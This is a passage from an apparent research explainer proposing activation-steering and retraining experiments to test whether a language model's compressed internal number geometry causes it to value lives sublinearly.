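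The next step is to shift a number's hidden state along the magnitude direction without changing the written number. Suppose the model values 10, 100 and 1,000 lives at 1, 2 and 3 million dollars. If the compressed arrangement causes these values, moving the state for 10 to the usual position of 100 should add about 1 million dollars, and so should moving the state for 100 to the usual position of 1,000. If later layers undo the compression, the second shift should add about ten times as much as the first. If neither shift changes the answer, the model may be using the digits or another direction instead.

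Wu and colleagues used controls that would make the result easier to trust. They set the strength of each shift as a fraction of the hidden state's length, chose the layer and strength on separate examples, and compared the effect with that of random directions. They also found that steering effects rise with strength and then fall, as strong shifts start to damage the model's output. A researcher who used large shifts could mistake this damage for diminishing sensitivity to lives, so the shifts should stay small.

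The test can refute the geometric account more easily than confirm it, because a model that had learned a logarithmic valuation from human writing would also produce equal changes. The shift would make such a model treat 10 lives as 100, so it too would add 1 million dollars for each tenfold step.

Repeating the test with other goods would help, because the geometric account predicts equal steps for all of them. If the steps are equal for lives but grow tenfold for litres of paint, the model has learned different ways of converting the same positions into values. Another check uses the extra gap that several models have between two-digit and three-digit numbers. If the value is read off the axis, it should jump more between 99 and 100 lives than between 98 and 99. People can be sensitive to such boundaries too, so the test should also check whether models with larger gaps show larger jumps.

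The most decisive test would change the geometry through training. A researcher could train two models on the same text, except that in one model's copy, large numbers would be as common as small ones in passages unrelated to lives or money. If that model developed a more evenly spaced number axis and also valued lives more in proportion to their number, the geometry would be a likely cause. If only the axis changed, the model would more likely have learned its valuations from what people write about lives.
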